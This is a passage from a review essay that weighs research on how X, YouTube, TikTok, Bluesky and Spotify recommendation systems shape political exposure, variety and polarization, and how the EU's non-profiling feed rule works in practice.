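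Gauthier and colleagues tested this in two ways. They reweighted the data so that the two starting groups had the same demographic profile, and the results held. They also used participants' characteristics to predict who would start on the chronological feed, and found that this predicted choice did not explain who responded to the treatment. Both tests account only for measured traits, and the researchers acknowledge that others, such as a desire for control, could influence both the feed someone picks and how they react to its content.

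The group averages in the table fit the paper's explanation fairly well. After seven weeks, people newly switched to the ranked feed gave answers close to those of people who had used it all along, and only the group that stayed on the chronological feed differed from the rest. However, the two starting groups might have had different political views for other reasons, so this resemblance could be a coincidence.

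The evidence is strongest that switching the algorithm on changed both follows and some attitudes, because chance decided who in the chronological group switched. It is weaker that the new follows caused the change in attitudes, or that they explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), the effects persist "even after users return to a chronological feed", but the study did not observe anyone switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back. A direct test would switch the algorithm on for a random group of chronological users, then switch it off again for a random half of them and track both halves.

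The paper also cites experiments in which people stopped using Facebook, one of which reduced political polarization. Leaving a platform cuts off posts from followed accounts as well as suggested ones, so an effect on polarization is consistent with the paper's explanation. But leaving also removes everything else the platform offers and frees up time.

The direction of the shift may be specific to X in 2023, and could differ in another country or on another platform. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argued that the algorithm promotes whatever political content is most engaging, which in this case was more conservative. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unchanged, but the sample was too small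 to test this reliably.

This experiment and the Facebook one both used the platforms' own algorithms. Rankings designed by researchers have changed affective polarization on X, so feeds can influence it, even though X's own algorithm had no effect on it in this experiment.

### An audit of posts that provoke replies

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values people said they held with the values expressed in the posts X promoted. It did not measure anger, although the technology site Engadget headlined its August 2026 story about the research *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026).

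The team recruited 715 US users in September and October 2024 and recorded both of their feeds with a browser extension. Participants answered a questionnaire covering 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism, and a language model estimated which of these values each post expressed. Using only posts from accounts the participants followed, the researchers calculated which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed. This separates the effect of ranking posts from followed accounts from the effect of adding strangers' posts, which the 2023 experiment had combined.

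A rank correlation measured how closely the values favoured by a set of posts matched a person's own. It is 1 if the posts favour values in the same order as the person ranks them, and −1 if the order is reversed. For posts from followed accounts before ranking, the average was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. For the values that ranking promoted, the average was −0.15.

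| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values promoted by the ranking | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People mostly like and repost things that fit their values, but they sometimes reply to argue. Because the 2023 code weighted replies far more heavily than likes, a few arguments could lead the system to show more posts like the ones that started them. The researchers think Democrats may be more exposed to this loop because they see more posts they want to argue with.

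The evidence is stronger for the mismatch than for this explanation. A second, preregistered study again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), but essentially none for Republicans (0.04). The analysis of personal engagement used only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. The measure of what ranking promotes also appears to be an average across all participants. If so, a feed that favoured the same values for everyone could produce the partisan gap without learning what provokes each user. Epstein told Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that more research would be needed to explain the gap, and the paper calls for a causal test of the loop.

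The mismatch is almost the reverse of a filter bubble, since the ranking favoured posts that fit users' values less well than posts from the accounts they had chosen to follow. It can still narrow the options users see. If posts a user would value drop far down the feed to make room for arguments, the user may never reach them, even though the feed has become more politically varied. Epstein warned in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that feeds ranked by stated values instead might do little more than echo personal tastes.

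### How the feed has changed since 2023

X has since replaced much of the system that both studies examined. The 2023 version relied on hundreds of features that engineers designed by hand, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. In January 2026, X published a version built on technology from Grok-1, a language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The documentation in xAI's *x-algorithm* states that the company has removed every hand-designed feature and that one model now ranks posts from accounts users follow and accounts they don't together.

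Outsiders cannot rerun the 2023 feed for comparison. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an analysis from New York University's CSMaP, noted that the code released that year lacked key parameters, model weights and data. The figures for news outlets and conservative posts may be out of date, and checking them would require recording feeds again. The explanation for the lasting influence depends less on the details of the ranking, because any feed that shows users posts from strangers can change whom they follow.

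X kept adjusting the ranking during 2026. In July it began to boost posts between people who follow each other, according to *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026). In October Musk announced changes intended to make the feed depend less on likes, reposts and replies, according to *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* (Tom's Guide). X was developing models to predict how long people would view a post and whether they would finish reading it, but *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (IBTimes UK, 2026) described the effect on users' feeds as uncertain.

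After the value study came out, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that recommendations of ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude, according to 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (2026), a Chinese report based on Engadget's story. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial reading of the published code, describes labels for posts that push people to reply. The replies X expects a labelled post to attract would not raise its ranking, which could weaken the loop that Epstein and colleagues proposed. Mick could not confirm that the labels were affecting live feeds, because the final switch is missing from the public code.

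## YouTube: separating the recommender from the viewer's own choices

Someone who watches ten videos by far-right commentators in an evening may have clicked on whatever YouTube suggested or gone looking for them, and the viewing history looks the same either way. Researchers have randomly assigned people to different versions of the feeds on Facebook and X, but most research on YouTube comes from outsiders who could not do this. They have had to find other ways to separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's own choices.

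In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the best-known accusation against YouTube, arguing in the *New York Times* that it led people to ever more extreme videos, whatever they started with. This "rabbit hole" differs from a filter bubble, which offers more of the same without becoming more extreme.

Panel studies record what real people watch over many months, but not what YouTube offered them. Audits use sock puppets, automated accounts that behave like users and record what the site recommends, but do not show what a person would have watched otherwise. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) combined the two methods in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

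### Bots that share a history and then split

The team used desktop browsing data from 87,988 Americans, which the market research company Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. They picked 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each. Of the 125, 32 came from people who watched almost only centrist channels and 93 from a group that watched a lot of far-right content. The team deliberately over-represented the far-right group, whose histories made up only 1.12% of the larger sample.

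For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same evidence about all four. The control bot then watched the real person's next 60 videos. The second bot always played the top video in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the first 30 sidebar videos, and the fourth picked at random from the first 15 videos on the homepage. Including repetitions, there were 1,304 runs.

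Each video got a partisan score based on its channel, with 0 as the centre and a standard deviation of 0.08. The measure of interest is a difference:

gap = partisan score of what the person watched − partisan score of what the recommendation-following bot watched

For far-right viewers, a positive gap means the recommendations were more moderate than the person's own viewing. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in a user's viewing history. In a regression that accounted for the first 60 videos, the baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for a random sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 or 0.003, so twenty more would widen it by 0.04 to 0.06, or half to three-quarters of a standard deviation.

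The gap did not change as the bots went further, which is evidence against a rabbit hole effect. A smaller experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results. When the team scored videos by popularity instead of politics, it found no consistent effect in either direction.

A second experiment measured how long an old preference keeps affecting recommendations. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then watched videos from a centrist's history. After about 30 centrist videos, their sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's. The homepage changed more slowly, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. Starting with 120 far-right videos instead of 30 slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar. This is probably because the sidebar depends more on the video currently playing.

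### What a rule-following bot misses

The experiment does not compare YouTube with and without its recommender. The people in the panel also saw recommendations, and presumably followed some of them. Suppose a sidebar lists 30 videos, three of them far-right. A bot clicking at random will choose a far-right video a tenth of the time, while a viewer who seeks them out might choose one every time. Under this method, the whole difference counts as the viewer's preference, even if the viewer would never have found those channels without the sidebar. And 120 videos cannot show whether years of recommendations helped form that preference.

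In the experiment, mechanically following recommendations led to more moderate videos than these viewers watched. This is good evidence that the recommender doesn't push everyone towards extremes, but weaker evidence that it plays no part in what partisan viewers find.

Bots also give YouTube less information than people do. These bots watched each video for half as long as the real person had, up to ten minutes, and replayed months of viewing in two or three days. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) found that differences of under a minute in a bot's watch time caused large and lasting changes in what YouTube's short-video feed recommended. A replayed YouTube history also leaves out what people read on other sites, which may affect recommendations. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) sets out a test of whether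 visiting news articles elsewhere changes YouTube's homepage.

An average partisan score is also a poor measure of variety. A bot that watched only centrist news from one channel would score as moderate despite watching a very narrow range of videos. The results apply to YouTube as it was in early 2023. The company had changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less "borderline" content, and outsiders can't test the earlier version.

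### An audit that found one-sided recommendations

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They created 100,000 sock puppets and had each one watch 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political categories, ranging from very left to very right. They then recorded the homepage and followed the "up next" recommendations for 20 steps. They estimated a video's politics by looking at who tweeted about it and which politicians and other partisan figures those people followed.

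| Homepage recommendations | Very-left accounts | Very-right accounts |
|---|---|---|
| First video is from the account's own category | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| First eight: from the account's own category | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| First eight: from the same side, including milder videos | 57.2% | 68.7% |
| First eight: from the other side | 23.0% | 14.3% |

After following "up next" recommendations for 20 steps, very-right accounts got 37% more very-right videos than at the start. The increase was 70% after a single step, so the rise does not look steady. Very-left accounts saw no lasting increase. The videos shown to very-right accounts became only slightly more extreme, moving from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1.

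Earlier researchers had listed some channels as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. These channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. The share was small, but 36.1% of the accounts received at least one such recommendation, even though none had been trained on these channels. A viewer who starts with partisan but fairly conventional videos could therefore discover such channels through recommendations.

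Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from the comparison each one makes, and the same homepage could produce both results. For accounts that had watched only very-right videos, 48% of the first eight recommendations were very right. That is far more than accounts with other interests would get, so the homepage is congenial. It is also far less than 100%, so a person who kept watching only very-right videos would see more partisan content than the homepage offered. Haroon and colleagues emphasize the comparison with other accounts, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compare the recommendations with what the person would otherwise watch.

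The accounts' histories also differed. A hundred videos from a single political category give YouTube a much clearer signal than most real people's histories do, since even heavy viewers of far-right channels watch other things. Haroon's team scored individual videos, while Hosseinmardi's team gave every video on a channel the same score, which can hide differences among that channel's videos.

These differences don't obviously explain why the two studies conflict on the homepage. Haroon's team found recommendations most congenial there, while in Hosseinmardi's experiment the homepage led to more moderate viewing than the sidebar did. The reason may be that Haroon's team looked at the homepage straight after one-sided training, whereas Hosseinmardi's homepage bot had a more mixed history and kept clicking for another 60 videos. Neither study tested this explanation.

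Some audits use no viewing history. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), bots with no cookies started from a random video in YouTube's French news section and followed autoplay through the next four. This method can show what YouTube recommends to a new viewer, but not how it responds to a regular viewer's tastes.

### Giving people a one-sided menu

Studies that use bots can measure exposure but not changes in opinion. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments on a site that looked like YouTube. In the first three, participants began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. The researchers took the videos and the links between them from YouTube, but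 controlled how many recommendations came from each side. Some participants got balanced recommendations, with two videos from each side. Others got slanted ones, with three from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the other.

The menu changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos that liberals chose was 6 percentage points higher with the slanted menu than with the balanced one, while for conservatives the share of liberal videos was 12 points lower. If people had picked at random, the slanted menu would have shifted their choices by about 12 points. Viewers also contributed to the imbalance, as both liberals and conservatives picked videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict with either menu.

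Participants' attitudes hardly changed. They answered questions about the issue a week before and immediately after a session that lasted 23 minutes on average. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most comparisons between the menus showed no significant effect. Both exceptions came from the third experiment, on the minimum wage, in which slanted menus shifted conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05, both in the conservative direction. The menus had no consistent effect on trust in the media or on affective polarization, much as in the Facebook and Instagram experiments.

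The first video did shift moderates' views slightly when slanted recommendations followed it, which suggests that the surveys could detect some persuasion. The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole directly by showing participants a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increasingly extreme sequences had no greater effect on attitudes than the constant ones.

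The filter bubble imposed in the experiments was fairly mild. A menu with three videos from one side and one from the other has an effective number of 1.75 sides, compared with 2 for the balanced menu. The political posts in Democrats' feeds on X were much more one-sided. The experiments also covered only two issues and a single session, and Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from months of viewing or on a small group of susceptible people.

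A stronger filter bubble had a somewhat clearer effect. For *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test*, Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025) built a news recommender and tested it on 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the US. Over five rounds, participants chose articles about migration from lists of six. One version recommended articles that people with similar politics had liked, along with articles similar to those the participant had already chosen. A balanced version drew half its suggestions from articles that people with other politics had liked. The control group got random articles.

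The like-minded version made politically moderate people's views on immigration more extreme in both countries. For people exactly in the centre, the regression implies an increase of 0.13 in Germany and 0.14 in the US, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect seemed to disappear among people with stronger political leanings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Affective polarization did not rise in either country. In Germany, the balanced version reduced it among moderates but increased it among those at the political extremes.

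The size of the change in exposure may explain part of the difference from Liu's results. Compared with random articles, the like-minded recommender raised the share of congenial articles people read by roughly 30 to 40 percentage points in Germany and by 60 or more in the US, although the two studies define congenial content differently. The topic, format and measure of opinion also differed, so the comparison cannot establish that the larger change in exposure was the reason.

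The same exposure figures show how difficult it is to impose balance. Left-wing Americans read an average of 4.46 congenial articles out of five with the like-minded version, 4.38 with the balanced version and 1.22 with random articles. Ludwig and colleagues suggest that participants undid the balance through their own choices, but that may be only part of the explanation. Every politically uninterested American with the balanced version read five congenial articles out of five, which choice alone is unlikely to produce. Articles that other groups liked may often have been popular with this group too, so the balanced lists may have contained less opposing material than intended.

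### Short-video feeds

On TikTok, the feed picks the next video, and the user can only watch it, skip it or react to it. A bot that watches whatever the feed shows it is therefore closer to a real user than it would be on YouTube. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 audits run in three US states between April and November 2024. New accounts watched up to 400 videos favouring one party, then spent six days on the "For You" feed. A comparison group went straight to the feed.

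Both Republican and Democratic accounts got more content favouring their own party than the comparison group did. Republican accounts got about 11.5% more of this content than Democratic ones, and Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content from the other side. Most of that imbalance came from videos criticizing the account's own party, which made up 14.2% of the partisan videos for Democratic accounts and 5.8% for Republican ones. Videos praising the other party were rare for both.

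One-sidedness increased as the election approached. The researchers created new accounts every week, so the trend reflects changes in the platform or its content rather than a single user's path down a rabbit hole. Likes, views and other public measures of engagement could not explain the partisan skew, and the team could not identify its cause. They could analyze only the 22.8% of distinct videos that had English transcripts. The training videos were also not fully matched, since most of the Democratic ones came from office holders' accounts and the Republican ones more often came from independent creators.

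*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used more selective bots. They used a language model to check each video's description and transcript against the account's assigned interests. If the video matched, the bot watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, the bot skipped it after a second or two. The main part of the audit ran for about an hour a day over 15 days in September 2025.

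In one group, each bot account started with 25 cooking videos and 25 on a divisive topic, such as vaccines or US politics. Videos on the account's interests soon filled about 70% of the feed, but almost all were about cooking, even though the bots would have watched both. In a second group, accounts started with only the divisive topic but still watched any cooking videos that appeared. Over the whole period, the eight climate accounts together saw six videos on their topic, while the eight politics accounts saw 5,117. Politics filled 60% to 80% of their feeds for most of that time, mostly with videos from the side they had started with.

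The narrowing therefore depended heavily on the subject. TikTok may restrict topics prone to misinformation, or it may have more cooking videos that people like. The audit cannot fully separate these explanations, and Pecher and colleagues warn that TikTok may treat new accounts differently from established ones.

In January 2026 the team ran four more accounts that watched both left- and right-leaning political videos. About 85% to 90% of the political videos they got leaned left, the opposite of the Republican skew in 2024. News events, a change in TikTok's system or the different methods could explain the reversal. The way researchers train their bots can also affect the results. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that passively watched partisan videos did not develop clearly partisan feeds. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of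 TikTok* (2025) repeated several earlier audits and got significantly different overall results, so a single audit is a poor guide to how the feed behaves a year later.

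## Feeds with other rankings and user controls

Besides auditing a company's own ranking, outside researchers have replaced it to see what changes, using browser extensions that rearrange a feed before it reaches the screen. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports one such experiment, which studied 1,256 Americans on X for ten days in the summer of 2024. A language model scored political posts for eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged any post that expressed at least four.

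For a week, the extension pushed flagged posts far down some participants' feeds, cutting their exposure to these posts by 91% compared with a control group. Their feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). In a parallel experiment, participants saw more of these posts and their feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees. Flagged posts had made up only about a tenth of the average feed, so changing a small part of the feed was enough to shift attitudes slightly. The experiment varied the posts' hostility, though, not the range of views they covered.

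### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Facebook, Reddit and X. Between September 2024 and February 2025, the researchers' extension changed what US users saw on all three, and the analysis covers 9,386 people. When a user opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. Posts further down stayed in the platform's order. The control group's posts also went to the server but came back unchanged, so every group experienced the same delay.

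The team chose two of the five rankings and picked the other three through a competition. The researchers use "bridging" to describe content that helps people who disagree politically find common ground.

| Ranking | What it promotes | Posts added or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | None |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | The same, while moving down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | None |
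| Challenging Stereotypes | Posts that defy political expectations, such as a conservative supporting a Democrat | Replaces the most political 20% of posts |
| Diverse Approval | Political and social posts likely to interest supporters of both parties | Replaces all political and social posts, and adds more if they fill less than 15% of the feed |
| Add News | Posts from 95 reliable news outlets | Adds up to 15% of a user's daily posts and removes none |

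For Diverse Approval, a language model estimated how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Democrat and the average Republican would find each post, on a scale from 1 to 5. To qualify, a post needed a score of at least 3 for both. No actual Democrats or Republicans rated the posts, and the team did not systematically check the model's estimates. This ranking could reduce variety, since it excludes posts that appeal to only one side and draws everyone's replacement posts from the same pool.

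Add News was more directly intended to broaden what people saw. It drew a quarter of its candidate posts from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones, which gives an effective number of 2.8 political leanings out of a possible 3. The software then picked the candidates most similar to posts already in each user's feed. This step had no rule to preserve the political balance, so an individual user may have received a more one-sided selection.

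The 15% limit also restricted how much Add News could change. If a feed contains only left-leaning posts, its effective number is 1, and filling 15% of it with balanced news raises that number to about 1.5. It is less clear how much the rankings changed people's political exposure in practice, because the researchers have left their counts of political posts to a companion paper.

### Less polarization, but a slightly worse experience

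Averaged over the five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees out of 100. People became warmer towards the other side but cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1-degree change in the earlier experiment on X, but that figure covers only warmth towards the other party. They note that the gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year in the US, so the change offsets roughly two and a half years of growth.

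Only two of the five rankings had statistically significant effects individually: "Add News" (0.044 standard deviations) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (0.042). All five estimates pointed in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because every comparison used the same control group. A chance quirk in that group could have pushed all five estimates the same way.

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's blog post about its results, suggests that Meta's 2020 experiments found no effect because they tested different rankings. Limited statistical precision may also be part of the reason. The 2020 experiment on like-minded sources could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but the average effect in the Challenge was less than a quarter of that, and an effect that small could have gone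 undetected.

The changes in time spent were small. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X, and the team does not know why the platforms differed. Diverse Approval, however, reduced time on X. The increase on X still suggests that a company would not necessarily lose its users' attention by adopting a less divisive ranking.

Users' reported experiences became slightly worse, falling 0.038 standard deviations on an index of questions about meaningful connections, useful learning, negative experiences and content that seemed bad for the world. Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064) accounted for most of the decline. One explanation in the paper, that these rankings replaced posts users valued, could be true of Challenging Stereotypes. Add News removed nothing, so the paper's other suggestion, that negative news is unpleasant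 to read, fits it better. The extra news did not significantly improve people's knowledge of current events.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most social media use takes place on phones. At least 30% of each participant's social media use had to be on a desktop, and participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. The researchers therefore expect a larger effect if a platform adopts such a ranking everywhere. They also think journalists and politicians would adapt their posts to it, but the experiment could not test this.

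More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, so the comparison between them remains fair, although those who stayed may not be typical users. The rankings also started at different times. Add News began on Facebook on 21 October, less than three months before the final survey started in January. "Six months" therefore overstates how long its users had seen the change before that survey recorded their attitudes.

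### A news recommender with sliders

Users might choose quite different rankings from those researchers pick for them. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, built a political news recommender to test this and studied its use in late 2021 with 102 US voters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

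The system began with each person's views on 11 topics, such as abortion and taxes. It then recommended one article at a time until the person had voted 30 up or down, which took about an hour. Half the participants could only vote. The other half could also see the political leaning and interests the system had inferred for each topic, and could use sliders to change them. The software took this group to the sliders after every five articles, so the study does not show how many would have looked for them unprompted.

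The researchers compared each person's 200 highest-ranked articles at the beginning and end. Every article had a political rating from −2 (extremely liberal) to 2 (extremely conservative). Extremeness is the average distance from 0 in either direction.

| Measure | Average change with sliders | Average change with votes only |
|---|---|---|
| Extremeness (0 to 2) | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Political leaning (−2 to 2) | +0.29 | −0.10 |
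| Diversity of leanings (0 to 1) | −0.17 | −0.16 |

Most participants' recommendations started on the liberal side, so the positive change in leaning was mostly a move towards the centre. The researchers divided participants into thirds by how extreme their recommendations were at the start. With sliders, extremeness fell by 0.43 in the middle third and 0.40 in the top third, but rose by 0.15 in the bottom third. That rise was not statistically significant on its own, but it differed significantly from the 0.12 fall among comparable participants without sliders.

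A list can move to the centre and become less varied at the same time. A list split evenly between the five ratings and a list of only centrist articles both have an average leaning of 0, but the effective number of leanings is 5 in the first and 1 in the second. The diversity measure in the table is entropy divided by its maximum, so a fall of 0.17 means that the effective number of leanings dropped by about a quarter for a typical user.

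The sliders seem to have added little to this overall loss, since people who could only vote lost almost as much diversity. The paper's abstract, however, presents the loss as a trade-off for moving to the centre. Among people whose recommendations were moderately diverse at first, those with sliders lost less than those who could only vote (0.12 against 0.27). These subgroup results are tentative because each third contained only 34 people, and none of the differences between the slider and voting groups met the paper's stricter significance threshold for multiple tests.

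Liu, Shivaram and colleagues also asked participants how diverse their articles had been. People without sliders agreed that they had seen diverse political perspectives, but agreed much less after seeing a chart of the articles' actual leanings. Many users of ordinary feeds may likewise have little reason to look for a control, because they don't know how narrow their feed is.

### Custom feeds on Bluesky

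Bluesky, a social network built on an open protocol, has let outside developers create feeds since May 2023. The company called this "algorithmic choice" in *Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds* (2023). *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic work, explains what happens when a user opens a custom feed. Bluesky sends the feed's server a request with a token that can identify the user. The server returns an ordered list of posts, which can come from anywhere on the protocol, including accounts the user doesn't follow. The user sees only the ranked feed, inside the usual app.

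Many of these feeds are narrow by design. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) reports interviews with people who run them, including the creator of a feed for scientists that selects posts by keyword and has volunteer moderators for different fields. The person who chose the keywords decides what the feed leaves out. Someone who reads only that feed may see fewer subjects than before, but adding it to their existing feeds widens their effective option set by giving them easy access to posts they might never have found.

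Users can also write their own rules, but this has usually required some technical skill. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) presents a system developed at Princeton that builds a Bluesky feed from a description in ordinary language. A language model first turns the description into possible sources and rules about what to include. The system collects posts from those sources, and a language model scores how well each post fits. The system then ranks the posts by relevance, recency and popularity, using weights the user chooses. Users can inspect and change the settings at every stage.

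In *What happens when social media users take back control?*, Schwarz reports that researchers tested Bonsai, a tool for building feeds, with 15 Bluesky users for an average of 12 days. Participants found new content and filtered out posts they didn't want, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to. The study was small and had no control group, so it shows that such a tool can work, but not whether it generally broadens what people see. Someone who asks for "more posts about climate policy", for example, may see fewer posts about other topics.

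The effort required is likely to limit how many people use these tools. El Malki told Princeton University that not all users are willing to put in the work. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, point out that people on open platforms keep using the default version unless they choose another. Bluesky has since introduced Attie, which also lets users build feeds in ordinary language, according to *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are developing ready-made feeds for Bluesky too, which would spare users from writing their own.

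### The EU's option without profiling

On closed platforms, users depend on the options the company provides. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling. Profiling means using software to infer a person's interests, likely behaviour or other traits from personal data. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the rule also applies to systems that select advertisements.

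Article 38 does not require the alternative to be chronological or to offer more variety. A list of the most popular posts in the country could meet the requirement while showing everyone the same few accounts. The platform can also leave profiling on by default. *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023) notes that EU citizens had proposed letting platforms profile only users who opted in, but lawmakers did not adopt this stronger rule.

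The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in the Netherlands in 2025, arguing that users should be able to decide which timeline they see. The court ordered Meta to let users switch easily from the place where they view the timeline, and to respect their choice. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reports that Meta's apps must keep the choice when someone checks messages or closes the app. If a setting resets this often, many users will probably stop changing it.

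The appeal court upheld the ruling and doubled the penalty for failing to comply. By late August 2026, after months of testing, Bits of Freedom concluded that Meta seemed to be following all the orders. Its conclusion carries some weight because it is Meta's opponent in the case. The two sides were still discussing whether Meta had met the deadlines. Meta has taken the case to the Netherlands' highest court, so the rulings may not be final.

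Companies must also commission audits of their compliance with the Act. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found that the audit reports for Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although the two platforms have different users. It also found that the audits did not cover how people experience the controls, including whether they understand them and notice any difference in what they see. A company could therefore pass an audit even if hardly anyone used the option.

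### Having a control, using it and seeing more

Bits of Freedom does not report how many people have switched timelines. It says that at least 4% of users still had the old interface two months after many others had received the new one, but that figure measures how quickly Meta introduced the switch. As a rough indication of use, 24% of the participants who completed the 2023 experiment on X were on the chronological feed when it began. They were US adults who had agreed to take part, so the share could be quite different among European users of Facebook or Instagram.

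Even if a quarter of users switch to a chronological feed, the average change in what people see may be small. In the X experiment, the effective number of account types was about 0.4 higher in the chronological feed than in the ranked one. If 24% of users switched and each gained that much, the average across all users would rise by about 0.1. The benefit to those who switch could still matter, but people who never change their settings would get none of it.

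Switching feeds can also widen one kind of exposure while narrowing another. On X in 2023, a Democrat who turned off the ranking to get a broader view of politics would typically have seen a larger share of news but a smaller share of conservative posts.

A platform could give a random group of users a more prominent switch, then record who uses it and what everyone sees. It should compare everyone in that group with everyone in the control group, because people who change their settings may already have broader tastes than people who don't. Meta introduced the switch gradually in the Netherlands, so some users waited at least two months longer than others. If Meta chose the first users at random, it may already have the data for this comparison.

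## Spotify and Netflix: variety for one user and across the audience

In a 2019 Spotify experiment, personalized podcast recommendations seem to have narrowed what each listener heard while spreading the audience over a wider range of podcasts. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the results, and four of its six authors worked at Spotify.

The experiment ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019 and covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries, none of whom had played or followed a podcast on Spotify. Everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. In the control group, these were the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country. In the treated group, a neural network picked ten podcasts for each user, based mainly on the music they had listened to. The shelf disappeared once a user played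 or followed any podcast, so it mostly influenced their first choice of podcast.

| Measure | Popular podcasts | Personalized podcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Podcasts streamed per user | 0.077 | 0.099 |
| Entropy of categories, among people who listened | about 0.62 | about 0.55 |
| Difference between listeners | 0.710 | 0.753 |
| Gini index for the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts | 0.692 | 0.642 |

Personalization increased streams by 28.9% and the number of people who streamed anything by 36.3%. Among those who listened, average entropy was 11.5% lower. The paper calculates entropy (H) with natural logarithms, so the effective number of categories is e^H. For a listener with average entropy, that number fell from about 1.86 to 1.73.

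The other two measures describe the audience. "Difference between listeners" is based on how far each person's mix of categories lies from the average mix, and it rose by 6%. The Gini index fell, so listening was spread more evenly over podcasts. Some of this is expected, because everyone in the control group with the same gender, age group and country saw the same ten podcasts.

### Who became narrower?

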